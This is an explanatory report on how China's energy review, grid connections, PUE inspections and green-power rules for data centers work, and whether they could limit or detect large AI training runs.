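# Energy controls and power allocation as a means of limiting or monitoring AI training in Chinese data centers

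## What has to be approved before a Chinese data center can run?

A company that wants to build a large data center in China needs official consent for the energy it plans to use, and normally a connection from a state-owned grid company. Once the data center is running, inspectors can check how much energy it uses. Chinese planners wrote these controls to save energy, cut carbon emissions and steer investment, and none of them sets a limit on AI training. But training a large model takes a lot of electricity over weeks or months, so an authority that decides how much electricity a site gets might be able to limit training there, or at least notice it.

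### Power, energy and computing

Power is the rate at which energy is used. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts, and a megawatt-hour (MWh) is the energy that one megawatt delivers in an hour. A site that draws 10 MW all year (8,760 hours) uses 87,600 MWh, or 87.6 gigawatt-hours (GWh). National totals are usually given in terawatt-hours (TWh), each equal to 1,000 GWh.

*China's AI Boom Is Rewiring Its Power Grid* (Zhao, Fan and Han, 2026) cites an engineer at State Grid's northern Hebei subsidiary who said that the industry talks about energy volume, but the operating problem is the load at any given moment. The difference matters for AI because an allowance of 87.6 GWh a year covers 10 MW all year, or 40 MW for three months if the connection can carry it.

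Chinese energy rules use a third unit, the tonne of coal equivalent (tce), which measures coal, oil, gas and electricity on one scale. Fishman (2025), in *Testimony Before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, puts China's primary energy production in 2024 at 4.9 billion tce. One tce equals about 8,140 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of electricity by heat content, so the 10 MW site uses roughly 10,800 tce a year. Counting the coal that a power station burns to make the same electricity gives nearly two and a half times as much. Applying a threshold in tce therefore requires knowing which conversion the rule uses.

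Only part of the 10 MW reaches the computers. The IT load is the power drawn by servers, storage and network equipment, and power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the facility's total electricity use divided by that equipment's use. With a PUE of 1.25, a 10 MW site has an IT load of 8 MW and uses 2 MW for cooling and other overheads. *How China is managing the rising energy demand from data centres* (Yuan, 2025) gives a national average PUE of 1.48 at the end of a three-year action plan that began in 2021. At that PUE, the same site would have an IT load of under 7 MW. A rule that lowers PUE therefore lets an operator run more chips on the same electricity.

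Those chips do two kinds of AI work, training and inference. In a training run, many chips work on one continuous job to produce or improve a model. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. Because people make the requests, the load peaks in the daytime, on top of ordinary commercial demand. No customer is waiting for a training run's output, so training is easier to place far from cities, though an executive told Zhao and colleagues that the datasets are so large that companies sometimes ship them on hard drives.

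The size of a training run is usually measured in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations it performs. FLOPS, with a final S, measures speed in operations per second, so it relates to FLOP as megawatts do to megawatt-hours. Chinese statistics on computing capacity often use EFLOPS. One EFLOPS is a billion billion operations per second, which the rating agency Dagong Credit equates to about 500,000 mainstream server processors. Sustained for 100 days, it comes to about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Converting kilowatt-hours into FLOP requires knowing which chips were used, since newer chips generally perform more operations per kilowatt-hour.

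### From site to inspection

A developer planning the 10 MW site must first decide where to put it, a choice the central government tries hard to influence. In 2022 the government launched "East Data, West Computing" (东数西算), a plan to move data processing from the crowded east to the west, which has more land and power. The plan designated eight national hubs. Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei, the Yangtze River Delta, the Greater Bay Area around Guangdong and Hong Kong, and Chengdu-Chongqing are close to users, while Inner Mongolia, Ningxia, Gansu and Guizhou are remote and have abundant power. Yuan writes that western sites take work that can wait, such as offline analysis and backup, and eastern sites keep the time-sensitive services. The plan is backed by the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), which is the planning ministry, and the National Data Administration, a newer body under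 the NDRC that coordinates the country's computing network.

The hubs attract projects, but data centers are also built elsewhere. Datong, an old coal city in Shanxi province, is outside all eight hubs. Zhao and colleagues report that its computing industry used more than 6 TWh in 2025, about 40% more than in 2024 and more than the city's coal sector did.

Before construction starts, the project must pass an official review of its planned energy use, called an energy review (节能审查). The NDRC writes the rules, and its provincial counterparts, the development and reform commissions, are the main reviewers, though the level of government responsible depends on the project's size. The reviewers issue a written review opinion that sets the project's approved energy level. For the 10 MW site, the figure under review would be about 10,800 tce.

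The developer also needs a grid connection, and applies for it to the local arm of a grid company. That company is State Grid in most of the country and China Southern Power Grid in Guangdong, Guangxi, Yunnan, Guizhou and Hainan. Western Inner Mongolia, home to some of the largest new sites, has a separate regional grid company. The National Energy Administration, which also sits under the NDRC, regulates the sector. Getting connected can be slow because a new substation can take longer to build than the data center. Zhao and colleagues give 8 to 24 months for building a large computing center and three to five years for planning, approving and building a traditional substation. Some projects can draw part of their supply through a direct green-power connection, which is a private line from a wind or solar plant.

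High electricity prices can lead developers to build elsewhere, though they can't block a project. The NDRC sets the framework for grid charges, provinces fill in much of the detail, and large users buy the electricity itself mostly through markets. Zhao and colleagues report that a solar and wind project in Zhongwei, in the Ningxia hub, will cut a 10 MW computing center's electricity cost to 0.36 yuan per kWh, about 20% below the local average. That would save nearly 8 million yuan a year. Dagong Credit repeats an estimate that electricity makes up 60% to 70% of a data center's operating costs, so a discount of that size would reduce them substantially.

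Once the servers are running, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and its provincial departments can inspect the data center. In May 2026 the ministry put computing facilities on its annual list for energy inspection, alongside steel and cement, and subjected them to mandatory energy consumption limits, according to Dialogue Earth's *China calls for supervision of energy use and emissions in AI infrastructure* (2026).

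So several offices share the decision. In April 2026 the four central ones signed a joint policy, the National Development and Reform Commission's *Action Plan for Promoting Two-Way Empowerment Between Artificial Intelligence and Energy* (2026), and addressed it to their counterparts in every province and to the relevant centrally owned enterprises. The plan's purpose is to secure energy for AI, so using these offices to limit training would go against their current instructions.

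### How much electricity Chinese data centers use

Global Times' *China has 42 intelligent computing clusters with 10,000-card scale* (2026) reports that China's computing centers used 170 TWh in 2025 and that the country had 42 clusters of at least ten thousand AI chips, citing the National Energy Administration's first annual report on AI and energy. China used 10,368 TWh in total that year, according to the official figure in People's Daily's *China's total power use exceeds 10 trillion kWh in 2025*, so computing centers accounted for about 1.6%. Averaged over the year, 170 TWh is a constant draw of about 19 GW, more than 1,900 times that of the 10 MW site.

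The 42 clusters may account for only a small part of the 170 TWh. A server with eight Nvidia H100 chips, a common benchmark, draws about 10 kilowatts at full load. Ten thousand such chips need roughly 13 MW, or 16 MW with cooling at a PUE of 1.25. Forty-two clusters of that size, running continuously, would use about 6 TWh a year, under 4% of the total. The real figure must be higher, because ten thousand chips is the minimum for the count and some clusters are far larger. Chinese chips also have different power needs. Still, the 170 TWh is not a measure of large-scale training. *China's data center capacity set to top 60 GW by 2030*, an analysis from the consultancy Rystad Energy (Selvaraju, Deng and colleagues, 2026), estimates that AI and other high-performance facilities make up 39% of China's installed data-center capacity in 2026, and that share includes inference and smaller clusters.

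Other published totals for 2025 differ from the official 170 TWh. Zhao and colleagues give 196 TWh, or 1.9% of national use. Wood Mackenzie's *China's AI boom to drive data centre power demand to 774 TWh* forecasts a quadrupling by 2030, which implies a starting point near 193 TWh. The official figure seems more likely to be lower because the sources count different facilities, such as small server rooms, than because it leaves out cooling, but the published definitions are not detailed enough to confirm this. Cooling could not explain the gap by itself, because if 170 TWh were the IT load alone and 196 TWh the total, the average PUE would be 1.15, far better than the 1.48 that Yuan reports for the country two years earlier. Selvaraju and colleagues give the lowest figure, 1.2% of national demand, or about 124 TWh.

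These figures are easy to confuse with a much smaller official one, the electricity use of "internet data services", which the National Energy Administration publishes monthly. Its release for January to October 2026, 国家能源局's *2026年1-10月份全社会用电量同比增长3.7%* (2026), gives 89.2 TWh, up 40.8% on a year earlier. That growth rate implies somewhat under 80 TWh for all of 2025, less than half of the 170 TWh for computing centers. The monthly statistics sort customers by industry, so the server halls of banks, factories and perhaps telecom operators probably fall under other headings.

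The monthly series is still the best guide to growth in 2026. Internet data services used only 1% of the country's electricity in those ten months but accounted for about 8% of the increase in use. Their growth slowed a little, from 44% in the first half of the year (Xinhua, *China's power use rises as AI, high-tech industries drive demand*, 2026) to 34.7% in October (Xinhua, *Power use surges in China's EV charging, data service sectors in October*, 2026). In the hubs, computing's electricity use grew by about 39.5% a year over the last three years, and in Inner Mongolia by 66.5%, according to the energy administration's report, as cited by the People's Daily reporter 王 (2026) in *去年我国已建成四十二个万卡级智算集群*.

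Forecasts of Chinese data centers' electricity use in 2030 range from under 300 TWh to 800 TWh. The highest comes from a speech by Wang Hongzhi, head of the National Energy Administration, reported by 廖 (2026) in *去年全国算力中心总用电量1700亿千瓦时*. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under MIIT, expects 500 TWh, or 700 TWh if AI grows explosively. The International Energy Agency's *Energy demand from AI* projects a rise of about 175 TWh between 2024 and 2030, from a base that Yuan puts at 100 TWh.

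| Forecaster | Starting point (TWh) | 2030 (TWh) |
|---|---|---|
| National Energy Administration, in 廖 | 170 (2025) | 800 |
| Wood Mackenzie | about 193 (2025, implied) | 774 |
| CAICT, in Zhao and colleagues | 196 (2025) | 500 to 700 |
| Rystad Energy, in Selvaraju and colleagues | about 124 (2025, implied) | 289 |
| IEA | 100 (2024) | about 275 |

The Rystad figure is based on projects that companies have already announced, and its analysts expect more, so it is closer to a minimum than a forecast. Reaching Wang's 800 TWh would require growth of 36% a year for five years, roughly the October rate sustained until the end of the decade. That is possible, but the rate is already falling. Forecasts have also changed considerably in a short time. The base case in Wood Mackenzie's earlier *Powering China's data centres* was 479 TWh.

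None of these totals separates training from other data center use. The international data cover every kind of server along with its cooling, and Our World in Data's *Share of total electricity demand coming from data centers* (2026) warns that they allow no separate estimate for AI. The approvals don't isolate training either, since a review opinion sets a project's energy level but doesn't specify what its chips will compute. Can the offices that grant that energy still limit training? And can electricity use reveal a large run to Chinese authorities, or to anyone abroad? 陈 (2026) reports in *算力用电创新高 多地加码新能源,绿电直连新政开启消纳新模式* that Guangdong already tracks the consumption of its 307 data centers as a group. But according to Zhao and colleagues, grid operators have no clear view of what happens inside private data centers.

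## How does energy review decide whether a data center may be built?

Officials reviewing a proposed data center consider how efficiently it will use energy and how it will affect their city's or province's energy or carbon target. They can reject an efficient project because the area has little of its allowance left. The national rules are in the NDRC's Order No. 31, which took effect on 1 September 2025, according to LexisNexis' *NDRC Issues Measures for Energy Conservation Review and Carbon Emission Evaluation* (2025). Each province applies the order through its own implementing rules.

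### The targets behind the review

The NDRC introduced energy review through interim measures in 2010, before China adopted the system of targets that the review now supports. The NDRC replaced those measures with Order No. 44, which took effect in January 2017. By then the national plan for 2016 to 2020 had capped the country's energy use at 5 billion tce and required a 15% cut in energy use per unit of GDP, known as energy intensity. Chinese officials call this pair of targets dual control of energy (能耗双控).

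The central government divided both targets among the provinces. Over those five years Beijing and Guangdong had to cut intensity by 17%, Inner Mongolia by 14% and Xinjiang by 10%. Provinces passed shares down to their cities, and cities to counties. The 2016 review rules linked approvals to these targets by having the NDRC supervise local reviews of large energy-intensive projects according to how well each area was meeting them. Jiangsu's earlier rules went further and put the departments that managed dual control in charge of energy review.

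All of a new data center's electricity counts toward the area's total energy use, while its effect on energy intensity depends on how much GDP the data center adds locally. A training site in Inner Mongolia whose owner earns its revenue in Beijing or Hangzhou adds a lot to the region's energy use and little to its GDP, so local officials have a reason to prefer a factory that uses the same power and employs more people.

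When the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization (2022) invited proposals for new data centers, it made each district responsible for its project's energy use, which counted in the city's assessment of the district. Districts still had to meet their energy intensity targets, but the city was flexible about total energy use. An applicant needed at least 18 MW of rack power and, for each kilowatt, at least 200,000 yuan in annual revenue (including revenue from the business the data center supported) and 10,000 yuan in annual tax. For the smallest eligible project, that meant 3.6 billion yuan in revenue and 180 million yuan in tax a year. Few stand-alone training sites could meet these thresholds unless their owners counted sales of the finished models.

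The clearest rule for refusing projects for lack of quota is in a draft that the Beijing Municipal Development and Reform Commission released for comment in December 2025. The outside experts who assess an application must fail it if the project's total energy use and carbon emissions don't fit the district's requirements. A weaker sanction affects all applicants in an area. Under Inner Mongolia's implementing rules (2025), the regional reviewer can stop accepting applications from a city that is far behind on its targets, for as long as the reviewer chooses. Shaanxi's rules (2025) give the provincial commission the same power. During a suspension, a data center developer would have to wait because of other companies' energy use.

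In 2021, the energy quota was tight enough that some local governments cut power to factories. In April 2026, an NDRC official told Xinhua (2026) that the country had met its 2021–2025 targets for both energy intensity and carbon intensity, but called the situation "fairly grim". The official was explaining new guidance from the central leadership, which calls for controlling energy-intensive projects to leave "ample space" for high-quality ones. It mentions computing facilities as places to save energy and supports building them in a low-carbon way. Because the central government is also trying to secure power for AI, the guidance looks more likely to help AI data centers than to restrict them, though it may make little difference in a city that is behind on its targets.

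### From energy to carbon

A ceiling on total energy use counts a kilowatt-hour from a wind farm the same as one from a coal plant, which discouraged provinces from using the wind and solar power they were building. To fix this, the NDRC, the statistics bureau and the National Energy Administration issued a notice in November 2022 telling assessors to deduct each year's increase in a province's renewable electricity use, starting from 2020, from the energy use counted toward its ceiling. Provinces proved their renewable use mainly with green certificates, which record renewable generation. The notice covered the targets up to 2025.

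The exemption helped the province's score but did not change the review of individual projects. Inner Mongolia's rules sort projects by their total annual energy use, with no deduction for renewable power. The 10 MW site from the previous section counts as about 10,800 tce a year and needs approval whether it runs on wind or coal.

Dual control of carbon sets targets for carbon dioxide emissions instead of energy use, both in total and per unit of GDP. According to Climate Cooperation China's *Carbon evaluation added to energy reviews for investment projects*, emissions per unit of GDP are the main target from 2026 to 2030, and total emissions are a supplementary one. This order reverses once national emissions have peaked. The system for dividing up the targets remains. For 2026, the Shanghai Municipal Development and Reform Commission's *上海市2026年碳达峰碳中和及节能减排重点工作安排* (2026) provides for carbon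 targets for the city and each district, carbon budgets, and a warning system for districts and industries.

For the official, the 10 MW site is now a very different project if it runs on wind rather than coal. The site uses 87.6 GWh a year and would emit about 44,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide at about half a kilogram per kilowatt-hour, which is close to the average for China's grid. On wind power, its emissions would be close to zero. A province can therefore host a lot of wind-powered computing with little effect on its carbon target, and a carbon limit would do little to restrain such a site.

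How much renewable power helps a project in energy review depends on how reviewers count it. A private line from a wind farm reduces what the site buys from the grid, so the saving is easy to see. The saving from green electricity bought through the public grid is harder to count. Inner Mongolia's project form has a line for emissions from net electricity purchases, but neither the form nor the rules give a method for counting green purchases. Beijing's draft has applicants list green-power trades and certificates among their measures to cut carbon, and it makes a change in the renewable supply plan a reason to seek approval again.

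Provinces also differ on which projects need the carbon evaluation that Order No. 31 adds to energy review. Inner Mongolia's reviewer carries it out for projects with large emissions that could endanger the region's carbon targets, which may exclude a data center powered by wind. Beijing's draft would require it for every project that needs energy review. A Shenzhen draft would require it for projects that use at least 1,000 tce or 5 million kWh a year. An average draw of only 0.57 MW reaches the 5 million kWh threshold. The result goes into the same review opinion as the energy figures.

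### Who reviews which project

Inner Mongolia's tiers are listed below, each with the constant power that would use that much energy in a year. All but the top tier count electricity by its heat content. The chip counts assume H100 servers at full load and a PUE of 1.25, as in the previous section.

| Annual energy use | Average power | H100 chips | Reviewer in Inner Mongolia |
|---|---|---|---|
| under 1,000 tce | under 0.93 MW | under about 580 | none; the company files a declaration |
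| 1,000 to 5,000 tce | 0.93 to 4.6 MW | 580 to 2,900 | county ("banner") |
| 5,000 to 10,000 tce | 4.6 to 9.3 MW | 2,900 to 5,800 | city or prefecture ("league") |
| 10,000 tce and above | 9.3 MW and above | 5,800 and above | the region |
| 500,000 tce and above, key sectors only | about 190 MW and above | about 120,000 and above | NDRC |

The region would therefore review a cluster of ten thousand H100s. Other provinces set different thresholds. Under Beijing's draft, the city reviews projects of 5,000 tce or more, the same threshold the 2016 rules set for provincial review. A Zhejiang draft nominally keeps the 10,000 tce threshold but delegates projects of up to 50,000 tce, or about 46 MW, to city reviewers. The provincial commission would then review only larger projects before approval, though it would receive copies of the cities' opinions.

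The 500,000 tce threshold uses a different conversion. Reviewers calculate the project's energy use both by the heat content of its electricity and by the coal burned to generate it, and take the higher result. Coal plants in China burn about 300 grams of standard coal per kilowatt-hour, and at that rate 500,000 tce is about 1,670 GWh, or a constant 190 MW for a year. A rate of 290 or 310 grams would change the threshold by about 6 MW. By heat content alone, the threshold would be 465 MW. The same 190 MW site counts as roughly 205,000 tce on the scale that decides between city and region.

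Order No. 31 added this central tier. Under the 2016 rules, provincial reviewers handled the energy review even for projects that the NDRC itself approved. The NDRC now reviews projects of this size only in "key sectors" (重点领域), and the published rules do not make clear whether data centers are one of them. Inner Mongolia, Zhejiang and Xinjiang's draft rules (2026) all leave the list of sectors to NDRC policy. When the order came out, China Policy's *carbon emissions to be included in energy conservation review system* (2025) noted that the detailed procedures were still to come.

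Later documents differ on whether they include data centers. China Daily's *Plan eyes energy use, carbon emissions in key industries* (2026) describes an NDRC plan for nine key industries with high energy use and emissions, including steel, cement and coal-fired power but not data centers. The plan is for upgrading plants, though, and doesn't define who reviews new ones. MIIT's inspection list includes computing facilities, but it applies to sites already operating. In Shanghai, the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市经济信息化委关于组织开展2026年度工业节能监察工作的通知* (2026) directs inspectors to check those with more than 800 standard racks.

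On this evidence, provinces probably still review data centers of several hundred megawatts. The NDRC could easily change that. Provincial rules refer to whatever list the NDRC adopts, so adding data centers to the list would send every new site above about 190 MW to one office in Beijing for review, without any province rewriting its rules.

### Getting approval in Inner Mongolia

Suppose the company wants to build its 10 MW site in Inner Mongolia. The site's energy use of 10,800 tce is just above the threshold for regional review. If the company declared 9 MW, the city would review the project instead, and if it divided the site into smaller projects, the review would move to a still lower level. The rules forbid splitting or merging projects to avoid review, and reviewers revoke the approval if they discover a split.

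The company first writes an energy report, or hires a firm to do so. The report compares options for the layout, processes, equipment and energy meters. It estimates annual energy use, with separate figures for fossil fuel, coal and renewable energy, and explains how secure the renewable supply is. It also compares energy use and emissions per unit of product and per unit of value added with national standards and the best domestic performers. Data centers have no obvious unit of product, so reports usually use PUE instead. The last part estimates how the project will affect local energy and carbon targets.

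A report this detailed should describe an AI site's servers, since they use most of the power, but it has no heading for what the servers will compute or for whom.

The company submits the report through the region's online approval platform, and the city's reviewer adds a formal request and a preliminary opinion, so the city has a say even where the region decides. If documents are missing, the reviewer has three working days to ask for them. An outside body then assesses the report within seven working days, not counting the time the company spends on revisions. The reviewer decides within 12 working days, or 22 if the case is complicated. If the two periods run one after the other, a simple case takes about four weeks. The company pays no fee.

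Reviewers check the energy and carbon figures, the efficiency of the main equipment, the planned savings and the site's energy management. They also check that the project complies with laws, standards and policies on energy saving and carbon reduction. That last criterion is broad enough that reviewers could use it to apply a new policy on data centers, but it covers only energy and carbon. A reviewer who wanted to refuse a site because it would train a large model would need a new rule or an energy reason.

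Some projects have an easier route. In Inner Mongolia, a development zone can pass one energy review for the whole zone, and companies building there then pledge in writing to meet the zone's requirements. Projects that the region or the NDRC must review can't use this route, so it is open only to data centers below about 9.3 MW.

After approval, the company must start construction within two years or the review opinion lapses. Shaanxi's rules define the start as the first excavation for permanent works, so leveling the ground or bringing in water and electricity doesn't count. A project that consists only of buying equipment starts when the equipment is on site and installation begins. By that definition, a company that fills an existing hall with AI servers needs approval before installing them. Beijing's draft would also cancel an opinion when a project finishes more than two years late.

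Large changes to a project during construction need the reviewer's consent. In Inner Mongolia these include changes to the owner, location, scale, main product, and main equipment or energy-using devices. The reviewer either agrees to the change or starts the review again. It isn't clear how this list applies to computing. Replacing ordinary servers with AI servers that draw several times as much power surely changes the main energy-using equipment, but moving the same AI servers from inference to training may not change anything on the list.

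Before the site goes into operation, or within six months of a trial run, someone has to check that the equipment, energy-saving technology and meters match the report and the opinion. Who does the check varies by region. Inner Mongolia gives its own energy-saving department authority over checks on NDRC-reviewed projects and leaves the division of the other checks to later rules. In Shaanxi, city officials check provincially reviewed projects above 100,000 tce, about 93 MW, and the companies behind smaller projects do the check themselves or hire someone to do it. Xinjiang's draft has officials organize the check and issue a report on it.

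After that, officials inspect a random selection of projects. Beijing's sample for the fourth quarter of 2025 included the second phases of a computing park in Fangshan district and of a cloud data center. According to the Beijing Municipal Development and Reform Commission's *北京市发展和改革委员会2025年第四季度固定资产投资项目节能审查双随机执法检查结果*, officials inspected both online on 2 December and found no violations. Online inspections are easy to repeat, but they presumably rely on records the company supplies, and the published results contain no energy figures.

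A company that builds or operates without approval gets an order to stop and a deadline to fix the violation. If it can't, the local government may close the site. Officials can also publish the violation and put serious offenders on a public blacklist, which brings restrictions from other agencies. Xinjiang's draft adds a sanction that would be harder to ignore because it would stop a data center before it had power. Grid companies would be barred from processing a connection, and banks from processing a loan, for any project that hasn't passed its review.

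### Using more than the approved amount

The energy level approved in the review still applies once a data center is operating. Officials in Inner Mongolia can order a correction if a site's annual energy use or carbon emissions, either in total or per unit of product, exceed the approved level by more than 10%. Beijing, Shaanxi and Xinjiang use the same threshold. A company that misses the correction deadline faces penalties under other laws, which the clause doesn't list.

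Shanghai published a list of data centers that had met its construction guidelines (Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization, 2023). The first is China Unicom's international cloud campus in Lingang, with 3,000 racks and 18 MW of planned power. The next three projects have the same figures, which were the minimum for applying. The list is separate from energy review and gives no approved energy level, but one can be estimated. With all racks at full power and a PUE of 1.25, the campus would draw 22.5 MW and use 197 GWh a year, or about 24,200 tce. If that were the approved level, a correction order could follow at about 26,600 tce a year, an average of 24.8 MW.

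Outsiders can rarely make the comparison with actual figures. Shaanxi requires reviewers to publish information on each review within seven working days, but the rule doesn't specify whether that information must include the approved energy level.

One weakness of the 10% rule as a limit on computing is that it applies to annual totals. The 10 MW site could draw 40 MW for 100 days, using 96 GWh, and stay just within the margin if it used almost nothing for the rest of the year. The annual energy figure by itself wouldn't reveal this, but the company would have trouble hiding it, because installing four times the planned equipment is a change of scale that needs new approval.

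The other weakness is that approvals often leave spare room, because companies have good reason to apply for a data center's full load and many halls then fill slowly. The government's 2024 action plan for data centers aimed for racks nationwide to be at least 60% occupied by the end of 2025. If a site at that level used 60% of its approved energy, it could increase its use by more than 80% before exceeding the approved amount by 10%. The rule therefore restrains full sites much more than those still filling up, which include most new AI sites.

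The order is also mild, because it gives the company time to fix the problem and the clause doesn't require it to switch anything off in the meantime. A company that was making good money from its chips, or was halfway through an important training run, might finish the work first and correct the problem afterwards. It could also apply for a higher level. To stop the run at once, officials would need a stronger power.

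### Projects that involve state secrets

A project that involves state secrets doesn't have to produce a separate energy report, and the reviewer doesn't review the project or issue an opinion. Order No. 31 makes this exception nationwide, and the provinces repeat it. The Chinese wording refers to state secrets (国家秘密), which is narrower than Climate Cooperation China's description of projects "related to national security". Only a body with the authority to classify information can decide what is secret and at what level, so an AI company can't claim the exception by calling its model a trade secret. A data center for the military or an intelligence agency very likely could use it.

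Inner Mongolia gives secret projects the broadest exemption. Small projects there also skip the review, but their owners must still file a declaration stating the expected energy use and enter it on the online platform. Secret projects don't have to do either. Beijing, Shaanxi and Xinjiang also require unreviewed projects to report their energy use online, and their rules make no exception for secret ones. This difference may not matter much in practice, because secrecy law would presumably keep a classified project off the platform anyway.

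The rules don't address mixed cases, such as a commercial data center with one hall reserved for a classified customer. If the whole site counted as secret, a lot of ordinary computing could escape review. If only the hall counted, the company would have to leave it out of the site's reported energy use, and officials would have trouble comparing that figure with the meter at the site's grid connection. A secret data center on the public grid would still have a supplier that knew how much electricity it used.

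## What do the efficiency and green-power rules demand of data centers in the national hubs?

The central government's July 2024 action plan for data centers set efficiency and green-power requirements to be met by the end of 2025. Projects in the national hubs had to reach a PUE of 1.2 or less, and new data centers there had to get more than 80% of their electricity from renewable sources. Elsewhere in China, new and renovated large data centers had to reach a PUE of 1.25 or less. The average PUE of all data centers in the country, including older ones, had to fall below 1.5. A 2013 guideline sets the threshold for "large" at 3,000 standard racks, each counted as 2.5 kW of design power, or 7.5 MW in total. The 10 MW site from the earlier sections, with its 8 MW of IT load, just qualifies.

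The plan made renewable supply an important part of energy review, so a developer has to show reviewers where the green power will come from before construction starts. It also discouraged building where demand was weak, as cities were not, in principle, supposed to plan large new data centers if their existing ones were less than half full. Local governments had to speed up energy reviews and secure power for computing centers in the state's own AI program.

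For 2030, the plan sets no numerical PUE target, only the goal of reaching an internationally advanced level. The 2026 changes seem to concern enforcement more than the numbers. According to Dagong Credit, the wording of the 80% rule has changed from "strive for" to "ensure". The April 2026 joint plan on AI and energy makes green electricity a key metric for new data centers, according to SCMP's *Beijing pushes AI data centres to adopt green energy under action plan* (2026).

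In May, MIIT decided to apply mandatory energy limits to computing facilities. These limits cap energy per unit of product, such as a tonne of steel. For data centers, inspectors use an efficiency standard, GB 40879, that grades sites by PUE. The lowest passing grade requires a PUE of 1.5 or less, and the next grade up requires 1.3 or less. A data center could double its electricity use and still meet the standard if its PUE stayed the same.

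### A lower PUE leaves more power for chips

Suppose a site is allowed to draw 100 MW. At a PUE of 1.5, 66.7 MW of that reaches the IT equipment. At the hub limit of 1.2, 83.3 MW does, a quarter more. In H100 servers, the increase raises the number of chips the site can power from about 52,000 to about 65,000.

An operator content with 52,000 chips would need only 80 MW at the lower PUE, saving 20 MW, as regulators presumably hoped. But the PUE limit doesn't stop the operator from using that 20 MW to run 13,000 more chips, and a company short of computing capacity would probably do so.

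Better cooling can bring only a limited gain, because PUE can't fall below 1. A perfect site would have 50% more IT load than one at 1.5 with the same total power. Changes in the equipment matter far more. China had 10.85 million standard racks and 788 EFLOPS of AI computing capacity in June 2025, according to Dai in *ASIA*, a consultant's guide for foreign investors. By March 2026 it had 14.45 million racks and 1,882 EFLOPS, according to China Electronics News (2026). Both capacity figures use 16-bit arithmetic, a common format for AI. In nine months, rack power rose by a third while AI capacity multiplied by 2.4. Some of that growth came from filling racks with AI servers instead of ordinary ones, and some probably came from newer chips. None of it came from lower PUE, because standard racks are a unit of equipment power that excludes cooling.

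### Rules for the servers themselves

The 2024 plan also requires new and renovated data centers to use servers that meet at least the energy-saving level in the national standard GB 43630 and in an industry-association standard for the most efficient models.

The national standard probably doesn't cover most AI training equipment. According to Uptime Institute's *China* (2025), it applies to general-purpose tower and rack servers with one or two processors, and excludes blade servers, high-performance systems and storage devices. A server with eight H100s isn't a general-purpose machine, and most of its power goes to the AI chips, though someone could argue that the standard covers it because it usually also has two ordinary processors. Press reports in 2025 described a separate NDRC efficiency requirement for AI chips and said that Nvidia's H20, which was made for the Chinese market, didn't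 meet it.

A measure of energy per unit of computing would cover any kind of server. The 2024 plan called for national standards and testing tools for this measure. Wu's *China targets greener AI data centres, heavy industry* reports that in 2026 the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council asked for improvement on it. In November 2025, Uptime Institute still described the standards and tools as something China needed. One difficulty is deciding what to count as computing. A chip's rated speed is easy to look up, but real training jobs run well below it, and two chips with the same rating can perform very differently because of their memory and networking.

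Even a good measure of efficiency would tend to increase computing if officials used it to set a minimum. If a site's electricity is fixed and its chips must do 20% more work per kilowatt-hour, the site will do 20% more computing. The exception is a company that can't get chips good enough to pass. If Chinese-made chips did less work per kilowatt-hour than Nvidia's, a strict minimum would hurt the domestic suppliers that the government wants to support.

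### How inspectors check PUE

PUE is a data center's annual electricity use divided by that of its IT equipment, and MIIT's 2024 inspection handbook explains how to measure both. The operator has to meter continuously for a year, so it can't report only the cold months. It may choose among three measurement standards but has to name the one it used. To measure roughly the facility's total, meters go on the low-voltage side of the transformers and on the circuits from the backup generators. To measure the IT load, they go at the output of the uninterruptible power supply (UPS), the battery-backed equipment that feeds the servers.

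Measuring IT load at the UPS can understate PUE. A 100 MW site whose servers draw 70 MW has a true PUE of 1.43. If 10 MW of pumps and fans also run from the UPS and nobody subtracts them, the operator will report an IT load of 80 MW and a PUE of 1.25.

A well-designed site can also exceed its PUE limit because it is half empty. A 100 MW site with a PUE of 1.2 at full load has 16.7 MW of overhead. If half of that overhead stays constant when servers are idle or missing, the PUE rises to 1.3 at half load. The inspection form therefore includes both the design PUE and the measured PUE, but only the design figure is available when a reviewer approves a project before construction.

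An inspection body working for the local industry department first checks that the company's own report is complete and consistent, then visits the site. Inspectors look at meter certificates, raw readings, monthly records and bills. They recalculate the PUE and sign the result with a company manager. If they find wasteful energy use, the company gets a written recommendation to improve. The handbook covers all large data centers and suggests including other major energy users above 10 million kWh a year, an average draw of about 1.1 MW.

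The operator must also describe the site's computing on the form, which the energy report in a review doesn't have to do. The operator gives the share of its servers built around ordinary processors and the share built around GPUs, the type of chip most AI training uses. It also states the kind of work the servers do, such as AI training, AI inference, scientific computing or "mixed". A separate table lists total and IT electricity use for each month. An inspector could therefore learn that a site trains models and how much electricity its servers use each month. But no PUE limit depends on the type of work, so an inspector has little reason to question what the operator reports about it.

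Officials were already inspecting data centers before May 2026, when MIIT decided that local departments should in principle inspect every company in 14 sectors, including computing facilities, during 2026 and 2027. China Electronics News reports that the departments must also publish the names of violators and check on companies that broke the rules in 2025.

In a notice of August 2026, the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization listed 24 sites for detailed inspection under the key-sector heading. Seven are in heavy industry, including the steelmaker Baosteel and a cement works. The other 17 are computing facilities, including two buildings of Tencent's AI computing center and one building of an Alibaba computing center. A longer list has 94 computing facilities above 800 standard racks, or 2 MW. It includes SenseTime's AI computing center and a China Unicom cloud data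 center in Lingang that is probably the 18 MW campus from the previous section.

The operators of the 17 facilities had until 11 September to submit self-reports, following MIIT's handbooks. If MIIT still uses the 2024 form for data centers, Tencent and Alibaba have had to tell the city what computing those facilities do. Operators on the longer list, including SenseTime, had the same deadline for a narrower report on whether they had met their energy limits in 2025. The commission will use the reports to decide where to send inspectors, so a company that reports a good PUE is less likely to be inspected soon. The published lists give no electricity figures.

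### Proving that power is green

A data center proves its green-power share with certificates, each representing 1,000 kWh of renewable generation. An operator can buy power and certificates together directly from a wind or solar plant, or buy certificates alone. According to Uptime Institute, certificates became the only official proof in 2025. Some sites also receive renewable power through a direct connection.

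Certificates cover a data center's annual electricity use, regardless of when it used the power. A cluster in Inner Mongolia that trains through a windless night runs largely on coal power, but its owner can cover that use with certificates from a windy afternoon. The July 2025 notice on renewable targets from the NDRC and the National Energy Administration sets a stricter method for provinces. They count mainly the renewable power they consumed, with certificates from other provinces as a supplement, while data centers and other listed industries count certificates.

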